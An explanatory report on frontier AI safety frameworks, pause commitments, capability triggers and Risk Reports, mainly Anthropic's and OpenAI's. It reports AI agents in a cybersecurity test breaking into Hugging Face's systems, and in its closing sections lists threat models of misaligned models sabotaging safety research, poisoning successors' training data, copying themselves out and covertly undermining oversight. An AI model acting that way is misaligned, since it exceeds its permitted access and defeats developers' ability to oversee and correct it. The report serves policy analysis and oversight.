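# Risk reports and pause commitments in frontier AI safety frameworks, and how far they bind developers

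## What safety frameworks are and what makes an obligation bind

A frontier developer is a company, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, that trains AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. A safety framework is such a company's published plan for assessing and limiting catastrophic risk from its models. It sets out which dangerous abilities the company will test for and what safeguards it will add when a model shows them. Anthropic published the first one in September 2023. The number of companies with a framework more than doubled during 2025, to at least 12, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), a review of the evidence on AI risk by an international group of researchers.

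Documents define "catastrophic" very differently. Anthropic (2023) used it to mean thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The company's current policy reserves the word for the most severe harms, such as threats to human existence. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, sets a much lower threshold. According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the statute in an archive of AI policy documents, the threshold is a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also have contributed in a particular way, for example by giving expert-level help with a weapon or by evading its developer's control.

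A statute also has to define exactly who must obey it. California defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Only "large" frontier developers must publish a framework. These are developers whose revenue, combined with their affiliates' revenue, exceeded 500 million dollars in the previous calendar year.

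### How an if-then commitment works

Most frameworks developed around the if-then commitment, a promise that if a model has capability X, safeguard Y will be in place, and that the developer will delay if it is not. A primer from the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, gives a detailed example of such a promise for a model that could take the place of an expert adviser and guide a novice through making a chemical or biological weapon.

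The developer first describes the ability that sets off the promise, the "tripwire". Here it is the ability to advise a malicious person, back and forth, to the point where that person has a substantial chance of producing and releasing a weapon of mass destruction. The developer then has to find out whether a model has that ability. If the model lacks it, the commitment adds no cost. If the model has it, two safeguards come due:

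- The developer may offer the model only in settings where a determined person would reliably fail to get the advice out of it.
- The developer may store the model only where a terrorist group would be highly unlikely to obtain its weights, the learned numbers that make up the model.

A developer that cannot manage both should not deploy the model, or even keep it, until it can. It would probably have to pause earlier, at the first warning signs, because if it waits for the tripwire, it will already have broken its promise not to hold such a model.

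Training a model to refuse dangerous requests and securing its weights each address a risk that the other leaves open. Users find "jailbreaks", patterns of dialogue that get round the refusals. Even a model that nobody could jailbreak would be dangerous if its weights leaked, since anyone who has the weights can undo its refusal training.

The conditional form is also politically attractive because people who disagree about whether dangerous models are close can still agree on what a developer should do if one arrives. The required response can also vary with the level of risk. Under its mid-2024 framework, OpenAI rated each model low, medium, high or critical in four categories of risk. It could release only models that scored medium or below with safeguards in place, and could continue developing only those that scored high or below.

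Anthropic's first policy had the same structure. It sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely modelled on the US biosafety levels for handling dangerous pathogens, and set measures for storing and deploying models at each level. Level 3 included models that would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines and textbooks.

In May 2025 Anthropic applied the level 3 measures for the first time, to Claude Opus 4. They included classifiers, separate systems that monitor questions and answers in real time and block a narrow class of weapons-related content. More than 100 security controls protected the model's weights. Anthropic said at the time that it had not determined whether Opus 4 needed these protections and was applying them as a precaution. OpenAI and Google DeepMind also strengthened the safeguards on new models in 2025. Bengio and colleagues report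 that in all three cases, tests before release could not rule out that the model might help someone create a biological weapon.

The commitment was therefore triggered by doubt, although it was written to be triggered by a finding. This is cautious when the safeguards are not too burdensome, but it is much less clear how a developer would respond to the same doubt if the safeguard meant a year's delay. Nine months after the Opus 4 launch, Anthropic (2026) conceded that preset capability levels had been far more ambiguous than it expected.

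### From company policy to law

Safety frameworks began as voluntary company documents. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund describe them as a foundation for later laws in California, New York and the European Union. The main dates are as follows.

- September 2023, voluntary: Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy took effect. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months.
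- May 2024, voluntary: the British and South Korean governments announced at a summit in Seoul that sixteen companies, among them Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and China's Zhipu.ai, had agreed to publish frameworks before the next summit, in France. The text in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) includes a pledge, "in the extreme", not to develop or deploy a model whose risks the company cannot keep below its own thresholds.
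- January 2026, law: SB 53 came into force in California. Large frontier developers must publish a framework and comply with it.
- August 2026, law: the European Commission gained powers to enforce the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, the class of model that can do many different tasks. A code of practice fills in what the rules mean for safety and security.
- January 2027, law: New York's RAISE Act takes effect, with its own requirement that frontier developers publish frameworks.
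- 2028, law: Illinois begins to require annual independent audits of developers' compliance.

The United States has no federal counterpart. Tam, a Baker McKenzie lawyer who has surveyed the American rules, describes the administration's approach as largely voluntary and industry-led, with the White House Accord on Super Intelligence as one example. Several bipartisan bills in Congress would require independent audits or incident reports, but none has become law. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) found that most risk management by AI developers worldwide was still voluntary as of February 2026.

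A legal duty to have a safety framework does little to determine how good the framework must be. Under SB 53, a large developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework that describes its approach to ten subjects, including how it sets capability thresholds, applies safeguards when a model reaches them, and uses outside assessors. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, the bill does not prescribe any particular standards, and developers have only to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks. The state therefore enforces a rule whose content the developer chose, so a developer that promises less has fewer commitments it could breach.

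It can even be unclear which document the law covers. Anthropic calls its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) voluntary and addresses its statutory duties in separate documents, including its Frontier Compliance Framework. A promise that appears only in the voluntary policy may therefore fall outside the duty to comply under California law. But the statute defines a framework broadly, as documented protocols to manage, assess and mitigate catastrophic risks, so a lawyer could argue that the policy counts as one.

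### Enforcement strength and credibility

Whether an obligation will hold depends on more than its legal force. It also depends on enforcement strength and credibility, and an obligation can have either without the other. Enforcement strength is what others can do to a developer that breaks the obligation. Credibility is how much reason others have to expect compliance when complying puts the developer at a disadvantage.

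Anthropic's launch of Claude Opus 4 is an example of a commitment that was credible without enforcement. SB 53 was not yet law, and the policy that called for the safeguards was the company's own. Anthropic applied them before it was sure the policy required them, even though the classifiers moderately increased computing costs and sometimes affected legitimate questions. This gave outsiders some reason to expect that the company would keep the same promise for its next model.

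The episode is good evidence about promises of moderate cost but weak evidence about expensive ones. Anthropic later described the cost of the level 3 safeguards as reasonable, and warned that the safeguards it had sketched for higher levels might be impossible to put in place without collective action. The same policy contained a promise to pause, which Anthropic dropped in February 2026. Before then, many readers had taken that promise as binding, though Williams and Freund had thought it unlikely that the company would ever pause.

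SB 53, by contrast, legally requires a large developer to comply with its own framework. Suppose the framework promises to hold back any model with the weapons capability until both safeguards work. If the developer releases such a model without them, California's Attorney General can sue, a power that no purely voluntary policy gives an outsider. But the penalty is capped at one million dollars per violation, which is at most 0.2 per cent of a large developer's annual revenue. The developer can also avoid the breach by changing the promise before the release. It doesn't need anyone's approval under the statute, but it must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. The law alone therefore gives little reason to expect the developer to hold back a finished and profitable model for months.

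The fine may understate the consequences of breaking a commitment. Williams and Freund argue that if Anthropic had deployed a model without adequate safeguards under its old pause promise, it would have faced significant public scrutiny and possibly regulatory intervention. That is plausible, and it probably matters more to a large company than a million dollars. But that promise was voluntary. If concern for reputation is the main reason companies comply, the legal duty adds less than it seems to, and its main contribution may be to make the company put a promise in writing, where others can see if it is broken.

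### Six questions to put to any obligation

Someone who has to draft a clause or predict whether it will survive pressure needs narrower questions than "Does it bind?" Each of the six below has a first answer based on the weapons commitment in version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, from July 2026.

1. What sets off the duty? A trigger can be a capability, an incident or a date. Here it is a capability: a model that can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and then use a chemical or biological weapon with serious potential for catastrophic damage. "Significantly" leaves room for argument. A date leaves much less, and Anthropic also has duties of that sort, such as a report on its overall risk every three to six months.

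2. Who decides that something has set it off? A developer that pays for the safeguards has a motive to read an unclear test result as a pass. At Anthropic the final judgement on the risk assessment lies with the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, a member of staff who is responsible for carrying out the policy. Under SB 53, too, the developer defines its own thresholds and assesses its models against them.

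3. Whom must the developer tell? People who never hear of a finding cannot act on it. The audience may be the public, a regulator, a board of directors or the company's own staff, and each can do something different with the news. Anthropic publishes its risk assessments with some passages removed and shows the full text to at least 200 employees. California receives summaries of some internal assessments in confidence.

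4. Who can check? Disclosure lets outsiders read what a developer has concluded, but they need access to the evidence to know whether it is right. Anthropic's policy makes outside review of a risk assessment compulsory in two situations. In the first, a model has crossed the threshold for automating AI research and the published report omits important information. In the second, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body with a role in the company's governance, requests a review. Reaching the weapons threshold does not by itself bring in a reviewer.

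5. What does a breach cost? The useful comparison is with the cost of compliance, since a penalty that would frighten a small firm may be trivial beside the revenue from a new model. For a purely voluntary promise the cost is mostly reputation: criticism in public, and anger among employees who joined because of the policy.

6. Who can rewrite the rule? A strong answer here protects the other five, because a developer that can amend a duty before it becomes expensive never has to break it. At Anthropic the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the trust. The company put five versions of the policy into effect between February and July 2026. Some of the changes were small clarifications, and one gave the trust more power over outside review. The February version, by Anthropic's own description, was a comprehensive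 rewrite.

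## Setting the trigger, and who may change it

An obligation takes effect only when its trigger occurs, so a drafter has to ask how precisely the text can describe the trigger and how easily a developer could avoid declaring that it has occurred. A good answer to one question doesn't guarantee a good answer to the other. For example, a threshold can be an exact number that only the developer is able to measure.

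### Kinds of trigger

| Trigger | Example | How precisely can a text state it? | How could a developer avoid declaring it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | California's line of 10^26 operations | Very precisely | Train just below the line, or count operations favourably |
| Revenue | California's line of $500 million a year | Very precisely | Hard for an established company; a young one may fall below it anyway |
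| Calendar date | Anthropic's Risk Report, due every three to six months | Exactly | Miss the deadline in plain view, or lengthen the interval |
| Incident | AI agents breaking into another company's systems | Fairly well, if the text lists the events | Monitor too little to notice, or classify the event as something milder |
| Start of internal deployment | A waiting period before a new model helps to build the next one | Fairly well, if the text separates testing from use | Describe early use as a test or a partial roll-out |
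| Capability threshold | The ability to automate AI research | Usually poorly | Read unclear evidence as falling short |

California uses compute and revenue only to decide which companies its law covers. Both are easy to quantify, but neither measures how dangerous a model is. A developer with a more efficient training method could build a dangerous model below the state's compute threshold.

A trigger based on a date requires no judgement about the model, so anyone can tell when a deadline has been missed. But a dangerous model may arrive the day after a report. Anthropic tries to cover this gap by requiring itself to publish an analysis within 30 days if it determines that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks of misalignment or automated research than any it has analysed in public. That helps, but the 30 days start only when Anthropic makes the determination.

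A developer does not control whether an incident happens, but an incident can trigger a pause only if someone notices it. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Until then, OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on internal deployments and on its frontier runs of reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward. OpenAI acknowledged in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that this monitoring did not cover every run in which a model used tools. The same post describes a better-designed trigger. When the new monitoring system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts staff, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can conclusively establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

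Internal deployment matters because a model can do harm, or help to build its successor, before any customer has used it. On 30 November 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced a 14-day wait before the company uses a new frontier model to improve later ones. He recommended 60 to 90 days in the same post, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. Outsiders can't see when such a period starts, though the company can log it to the minute. Staff may also start using a model gradually. The Straits Times reports that Anthropic had delayed the "full" internal deployment of one model, and a drafter would want to know how much partial use the delay still allowed. Some critics think the present rules are too weak even as written. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, relays Nathan Calvin's complaint that Anthropic's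 Frontier Compliance Framework, its document for legal duties, has no binding provisions on internal deployment.

Capability thresholds target the danger most directly, but they are the hardest to write. To make them more exact, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (November 2026) suggests a series of shared thresholds, each of which developers could pass only after demonstrating sufficient safeguards. The thresholds would be based mainly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next part of a text, but also on other evaluations. A shared threshold is useful only if different companies can measure it in the same way. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity values are hard to compare between laboratories and miss gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας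 για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek summary of TechCrunch's reporting. Outsiders also can't verify OpenAI's published values, because the company calculated them with internal code.

### Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research

Anthropic's attempts to define a capability threshold for AI that automates AI research show most clearly how hard such thresholds are to write. The company added this one in version 2.0 of its policy, in October 2024, because it was concerned that such a model could speed up AI development beyond anyone's ability to evaluate the new risks. Anthropic has changed the definition repeatedly since then.

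- Version 2.1, March 2025. Anthropic split the threshold in two. The lower part, called AI R&D-4, was the ability to "fully automate entry-level AI research work". The higher part was the ability to cause "dramatic acceleration in the rate of effective scaling", where effective scaling combines growth in computing power with better algorithms.
- Version 3.0, 24 February 2026. Anthropic rewrote the threshold around the pace of progress. The wording included AI that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year".
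- Version 3.1, 2 April 2026. Readers had pointed out that this might mean doubling the progress of AI or doubling the productivity of researchers. Anthropic specified the progress of AI, since twice the research input need not produce twice the progress.
- Version 3.4, 8 July 2026. Anthropic ruled out one more reading. If progress is steady or slowing, the threshold is not met, even if progress would be dramatically slower without AI tools.

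Under versions 2.1 and 2.2, Anthropic had to produce an "affirmative case" if a model crossed the AI R&D-4 threshold. This document had to identify the most immediate risks from a model pursuing misaligned goals and explain how the company had reduced them. The main worry was sabotage by the AI itself from inside the company.

On 10 February 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the AI R&D-4 threshold. It added that "confidently ruling out this threshold is becoming increasingly difficult" and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Because of that doubt, it had already promised to write a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, whatever it concluded about the threshold. It published the report for Opus 4.6 on the day of the announcement.

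Version 3.0 took effect two weeks later. The current policy has no threshold for entry-level research work. The requirement to make a strong argument against sabotage is now a recommendation to the whole industry, which Anthropic expects to meet but does not guarantee. Anthropic may have dropped the test because it could no longer apply it honestly, but it did so just as its models were reaching the threshold, which could suggest a less charitable motive. The published record fits both interpretations, although the sabotage report counts somewhat in Anthropic's favour, because the company did much of the work without conceding that it was required to.

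Under the current text, Anthropic will consider the threshold met if it determines that either of two conditions holds. One is that its models could replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, which it defines as within a factor of five. The other is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress, which has several parts:

- Anthropic observes or expects progress in overall AI capabilities at double the baseline rate.
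- The baseline is both the rate it would expect without significant AI contributions to research and the fastest it has seen without them over at least three generations of models.
- It is plausible that automated research accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff or more computing power.
- If the trend continued, it would probably lead to even greater acceleration.

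"Double" the rate here means fitting two normal years of growth into one. Suppose that in a normal year computing power triples and algorithms become three times as efficient, so effective scale grows by a factor of 3 × 3 = 9. Double the rate would then be growth by a factor of 9 × 9 = 81 in a year.

Version 3.4 excluded cases where AI tools only offset a slowdown. If other obstacles would have cut annual growth from ninefold to threefold, and AI tools bring it back up to ninefold, the tools have doubled the rate of progress, since one year now brings as much growth as two years would have without them (3 × 3 = 9). But the observed rate hasn't changed, so the threshold is not met. Anthropic's reason for the exclusion is that the trend might then simply continue instead of accelerating. This choice is defensible if the aim is to catch runaway progress, but it also makes the threshold harder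 to reach. METR, a non-profit that assesses AI risks, found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. If that finding compares progress with and without AI tools, it would not settle whether the threshold has been met.

METR also examined Anthropic's Risk Report of August 2026 with access to private data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low. But it found it "plausible" that the models had crossed the company's early warning threshold by then. Two well-informed parties could therefore agree on the level of risk and still be unsure whether the trigger had occurred.

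By then Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and had to describe its risks to investors. In a filing of 2 November it admitted that it had failed to identify significant accelerations before they happened and might fail again, as the Romanian news report *Anthropic avertizează asupra riscului de a pierde controlul asupra inteligenței artificiale* reported. It also said that it might soon reach the threshold. On 10 November it filed an amendment declaring the threshold met, "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, compares this with the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, in which Anthropic stated that the model had not met the threshold but called that assessment uncertain.

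Zinner observes that both statements can be true, since one is about a single model and the other about the company's research as a whole. But the difference could matter to a drafter, because the policy requires outside review of heavily redacted Risk Reports only if Anthropic concludes that a particular model has crossed the threshold. A company could therefore declare that its overall progress has crossed the threshold, find that no single model has, and argue that the review isn't yet compulsory. Nothing suggests that Anthropic has made this argument, and METR had already reviewed part of its August report. A clause that named the company's determination as the trigger would remove the doubt.

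### OpenAI's decision on Astra

OpenAI faced a similar uncertainty about cybersecurity and resolved it in 25 days. Under its framework, a model reaches the "Critical" level in this area if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of all severity levels in many hardened, real-world critical systems without human intervention. A model also reaches that level if it can devise and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a high-level goal.

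On 7 August 2026, after a few days of internal tests on a model then called Astra, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out this level. It had reached that conclusion the night before, according to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, and extended its monitoring for dangerous actions to every application in which Astra acted as an agent. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the framework required the company to slow development until it had the right safeguards. But OpenAI had not classified the model. It called its assessment preliminary and continued testing before a final determination, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

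A developer makes a precautionary declaration when it accepts some or all of the duties that follow a finding because it can't show that the finding would be false. This reverses the normal burden of proof. An ordinary trigger requires safeguards only once tests show that the model is dangerous, so poor tests delay them. With a precautionary declaration, they apply until tests show that the model is not dangerous, which gives the developer a reason to test better. Anthropic moved towards this approach in version 2.0 of its policy, when it began to require an affirmative case that a model was sufficiently far from a threshold. It took similar steps with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, as did OpenAI in June 2025, when its models were approaching the "High" level for biology.

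OpenAI declared on 1 September that Astra met the Critical threshold. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the model first got a perfect score on a public test of turning known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI suspected that Astra might have seen the answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 serious and more recently disclosed flaws in V8, software that runs code in web browsers. Astra did far better on this test than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led tests, it also broke out of a hardened browser and took full control of a hardened operating system from an unprivileged account.

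That is strong evidence of dangerous ability. Treating a browser and an operating system as "many hardened real-world critical systems" still took judgement, and another company might have asked for more examples before declaring. But a working attack is much firmer evidence than an estimate of how fast research would have gone without AI, which probably explains part of why the two companies decided at different speeds.

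### Whether heavy consequences discourage a declaration

If crossing a threshold is expensive, a developer has a reason not to conclude that it has done so. This is a serious objection to if-then commitments that demand a lot of developers.

Anthropic's record gives the objection some support. The company judged Opus 4.6 to be below AI R&D-4 on evidence that it called too subjective. Nine months later, after it had rewritten the policy and dropped its promise to pause, it declared a more demanding threshold met on the basis of expected progress. We would expect this order of events if the objection were right. But Anthropic's AI tools had also improved, METR had just published its doubts, and a company that sells shares runs a legal risk if it hides a known danger from investors. Declaring AI R&D-4 would not have been very burdensome either, since it required Anthropic to write a document,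 and the company published one on much the same subject anyway.

The Astra case is a weaker counterexample than it first appears. OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring added about 20 per cent to the computing cost of the model use it covered, and it described the wider security work as bringing "great cost and delays to frontier research". It still made the declaration, but by 1 September it had already incurred much of this cost. In the same announcement it judged its safeguards sufficient for release, so the declaration did not block a launch. The declaration may even have served as advertising, since customers who defend computer systems want a model that is good at finding flaws.

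The statement of 7 August is better evidence against the objection. OpenAI made it when the required safeguards were still incomplete and the burden was still to come, though it could have waited for more tests. But OpenAI was under unusual scrutiny, weeks after its agents had attacked another company, and a developer under less scrutiny might not act as quickly.

Together, the cases support a narrower version of the objection. Companies seem willing to declare a threshold crossed when they can meet the resulting duty within weeks or months. No developer in these cases faced a duty it saw no way to meet, and one that did would be much more tempted to find the evidence inconclusive.

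A drafter can reduce that temptation by attaching duties in steps. Doubt alone could trigger lighter measures, such as more testing, closer monitoring and a notice to a regulator, while a firm finding would trigger more demanding ones. Anthropic similarly notes in its own policy that it may be sensible to add earlier or more measurable thresholds with less demanding safeguards.

It also matters who interprets the tests and how much they depend on the people who want to launch. OpenAI's arrangements came into dispute in August 2026. According to Constantin's *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026), the Financial Times reported that the company had disbanded its preparedness team in July, but OpenAI said the team remained.

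### Revising the rule

A developer that finds a trigger inconvenient can also change it. Anthropic promises to publish each new version of its policy by the day it takes effect, with a record of what changed. The record is good enough for outsiders to judge individual changes, including some unflattering to the company.

In 2024 Anthropic finished a round of evaluations three days after the three-month deadline in its first policy. It disclosed the delay in a review, and version 2.0 of the policy extended the interval to six months. Anthropic explained that the short deadline had forced teams to rush and that the extra days had produced better tests. Both claims are plausible, and the delay did no obvious harm, but the company still responded to a missed deadline by giving itself more time. The same review found that tests in one area had not been designed to establish the first policy's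 sixfold safety margin, and version 2.0 replaced that figure with informal estimates.

Anthropic made another change in May 2025, the month it first applied its level 3 safeguards. The security standard for that level already excluded protection against "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". A footnote in version 2.2 widened the exclusion to all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. Anthropic argued that the biological threat at this level came from large numbers of people getting round a model's safeguards, and that a jailbreak was more likely to allow this than theft by one of the few employees able to steal the model. The argument is reasonable for that particular threat. But the company narrowed the standard just before it became binding, and outsiders can't tell whether its security would have met the earlier wording.

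Developers can also show that they changed a goal because they reached it. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* keeps the original text of goals that the company has completed or substantially altered, so readers can compare a claim of completion with the original promise. One goal was to build an internal method of finding jailbreaks at least as good as the combined efforts of everyone in its bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders to find them. Anthropic set a target date of January 2027, recorded the goal as complete on 6 October 2026 and removed it two weeks later.

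Few other developers keep such records, and a comparison of 12 companies suggests that the problem is wider. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the frameworks the companies published after the Seoul summit. They used 65 weighted criteria, adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and gave equal weight to four areas: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the process. Each company received between 0 and 100 per cent on each criterion, and a firm "we will" earned more than "we may consider". Two researchers made the first assessments, and two others checked them all for consistency.

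The median score was 18 per cent. Anthropic came first with 34 per cent, for version 2.2 of its policy, followed by OpenAI with 33, and Cohere came last with 8. The researchers also calculated that a company matching the best score achieved on each criterion would get 54 per cent, three times the median. The gap was widest in governance, where the median was 20 per cent and the combined best score was 75 per cent.

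These numbers need care because the benchmark is deliberately ambitious and the scoring involves judgement. The researchers checked only whether a commitment appeared in the document, not whether it was well designed or whether the company kept it. SaferAI, which ran the study, had also helped G42, the company in third place, write its framework. A drafter can still use the 54 per cent figure to answer the claim that stronger wording is impractical, because each provision behind it had already been adopted by at least one company.

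Two companies revised their frameworks during Stelling and colleagues' study, which found that both had weakened some commitments without a clear justification. Google DeepMind's threshold for automated research had referred to acceleration "(e.g. 2x) from 2020–2024 rates". The new version dropped the number and dates and referred only to "historical rates". The company also replaced the names of three internal councils with "appropriate governance function", so readers could no longer tell who would decide.

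xAI, the developer of the Grok models, had committed in February 2025 to having outsiders test its safeguards and to notifying law enforcement "immediately" in certain cases. In August it dropped the first promise and changed the second to "may notify". Its draft had also contained specific capability thresholds, which the final version lacked. Grok 4, which the company had released in July, exceeded the draft's cyber thresholds. This looks bad, but xAI may have had other reasons, and without a published explanation nobody outside can separate a correction from a retreat. Stelling and colleagues contrast these changes with Anthropic's version 3.0, in which the company removed its promise to pause but explained its reasoning at length.

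OpenAI appears not to have published a revised Preparedness Framework by early December 2026. On 18 August the company wrote that it would "evolve" the framework to bring together its new safeguards for training and deployment. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) described this as a rewrite. Six weeks later OpenAI was still working on a framework to codify its practices, according to its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* gave a further account of its methods in November. The latest known version is still the *Preparedness Framework* of 15 April 2025. Some of the company's most specific new duties, such as the 30-minute rule, are therefore set out in a blog post, which OpenAI could replace without amending its framework.

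Legal requirements only partly address this. California gives developers 30 days to publish a changed framework, which is longer than Anthropic allows itself. Developers that sign the European Union's code of practice must supply their frameworks to the EU's AI Office. But OpenAI, like Anthropic, covers its legal duties in a separate document. OpenAI (2026) calls the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach, yet explains its compliance with Californian and European rules in a Frontier Governance Framework, published in May. That document has its own update procedure. If the legal duty covers only the compliance document, a developer could weaken the policy that guides its decisions without notifying the state.

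xAI made its changes about four months before California's law took effect. A large developer that did the same today to the framework covered by the law would have to publish a justification, but it would not have to convince anyone that the justification was good.

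## Risk reports that developers publish by choice

Anthropic publishes Risk Reports, which periodically assess the overall risk from its models and explain why it thinks it should keep building them. A safety framework doesn't give outsiders this information, because it describes what a developer plans to do. In February 2026, Anthropic committed to publishing the reports in the same policy revision that dropped its promise to pause.

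Anthropic staff had tried out the format a few months earlier as practice for future duties. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) assessed the risk that models already in use would take harmful actions of their own accord, and found it "very low, but not fully negligible". They published the report with two reviews, one internal and one from METR.

### How Anthropic produces a Risk Report

Each Anthropic risk report must have a coverage date no more than 30 days before publication. The report must cover every model publicly available on that date. It must also cover any model in internal use that Anthropic judges to pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than the models in earlier reports. At a minimum, that includes any internal model used for large-scale, fully autonomous research.

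Because Risk Reports come three to six months apart, the policy also calls for Anthropic to analyse any model it releases that is significantly more capable than those whose risks it has already analysed in public. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), published in April between two Risk Reports, covers only Claude Mythos Preview.

The policy sets out what a full report must contain:

- For each kind of catastrophe, Anthropic presents its test results and safeguards and estimates the risk that remains.
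- It rates the overall risk and explains whether the benefits of its models justify it.
- It reviews decisions to start using models internally since the last report, and whether they still look reasonable.
- It lists noteworthy cases in which its safeguards changed or departed from the previous report's description, even temporarily.

Risk Reports have some binding effect under Anthropic's policy. When Anthropic describes a safeguard in a Risk Report, it must either keep to the description or track and report noteworthy departures. It can still weaken the safeguard, but it is supposed to report the change.

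Anthropic's specialists draft the risk report and colleagues criticise it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then approve it, along with any training or deployment plans that depend on it. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust normally receive the report only after that decision. Their approval is required, however, if the case for going ahead relies heavily on marginal risk, the risk that Anthropic's models add beyond what competitors' models already create. If Anthropic also considers industry-wide risk high, it must compare itself with its competitors and describe what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

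Anthropic may remove passages from its risk reports before publishing them, to comply with the law or to protect trade secrets, public safety or privacy. It must disclose that each redaction exists, and it aims to give a brief reason. The contents list of its first Risk Report, from February 2026, has one entry that reads only "Appendix redacted".

### Why a system card is not enough

A system card describes one model's test results and safeguards. A Risk Report uses much of the same evidence, but in it Anthropic must reach a conclusion about all its models together. A system card may show that a model did badly on a safety test without showing whether the company considers its models dangerous overall. In early 2026, Williams and Freund found that no frontier developer other than Anthropic explained its decisions to proceed in a structured way.

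Risk Reports also cover some unreleased models. The August 2026 report revealed an internal model called Model 2, which appears to be more powerful than Anthropic's best released models. The company has no plans to release it, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). A developer that published only system cards at launch could have kept such a model secret.

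System cards are more timely than risk reports. Anthropic published its August risk report on 14 August, but the coverage date was 15 July. It released Claude Opus 5 between those dates, so the report did not have to cover a model that customers were already using.

### The August 2026 report

The report runs to 186 pages and rates no threat above "low", according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the personal blog ai.rud.is. Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". It kept its rating of the risk from automated research at "low" but was less confident in it, partly because its models had reached the top of its best task-based tests. On a newer test, models try to diagnose problems that Anthropic's researchers had already solved. Model 2 succeeded on 62.8 per cent and Mythos 5 on 50.3 per cent, according to thezvi's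 *Anthropic Risk Report*. Anthropic thinks a score of about 85 per cent would indicate a model able to replace its research staff.

The misalignment chapter has the most explicit argument. Anthropic defines misalignment as a process inside a model that influences, or could influence, what the model does. The process must be one that a reasonable person who fully understood it would find unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or contrary to the model's published principles, and honest mistakes don't count.

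Anthropic considers eight ways in which such a model could contribute to a catastrophe. It could hold back effort across safety research or sabotage particular safety projects. It could help later misaligned models by hiding flaws in code or poisoning their training data. It could copy itself outside the company or keep running unnoticed inside it. It could undermine research at other AI developers or decisions in major governments.

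Anthropic argues separately that other routes to catastrophe, and misalignment that someone engineers on purpose, carry low risk. It divides what is left into three forms of misalignment and breaks the risk from each into three factors:

Risk = chance that it occurs × expected harm if it occurs × share of the harm that safeguards fail to prevent

Anthropic puts words on these factors instead of numbers.

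| Form of misalignment | Chance that it occurs | Harm if it occurs | Share that safeguards miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known: Anthropic has reason to think it exists | High | Low | Low |
| Unknown and pervasive: it appears in a broad range of situations | Very low | Not rated | Somewhat low |
| Unknown and context-dependent: it appears only in particular situations | Low, rated together with harm | Low, rated together with chance | Low |

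Anthropic's assessment of unknown pervasive misalignment depends almost entirely on its judgement that the likelihood is "very low". Anthropic says it has not seen severe misalignment of this kind in earlier models, which it trained in similar ways. When its researchers deliberately trained a model to be misaligned, the resulting behaviour was easy to notice. Anthropic also thinks its tests before release give it many chances to detect misalignment. It admits that the Hugging Face attack has made it less confident in part of this argument.

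These reasons all assume that a misaligned model would leave visible signs. Anthropic therefore first claims that its models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", meaning the ability to undermine the company's oversight on purpose. In tests, the models were poor at reasoning without writing out their steps, at leaving things out of their written reasoning and at disguising their actions. Anthropic acknowledges that many of its other claims would fail if this one were false.

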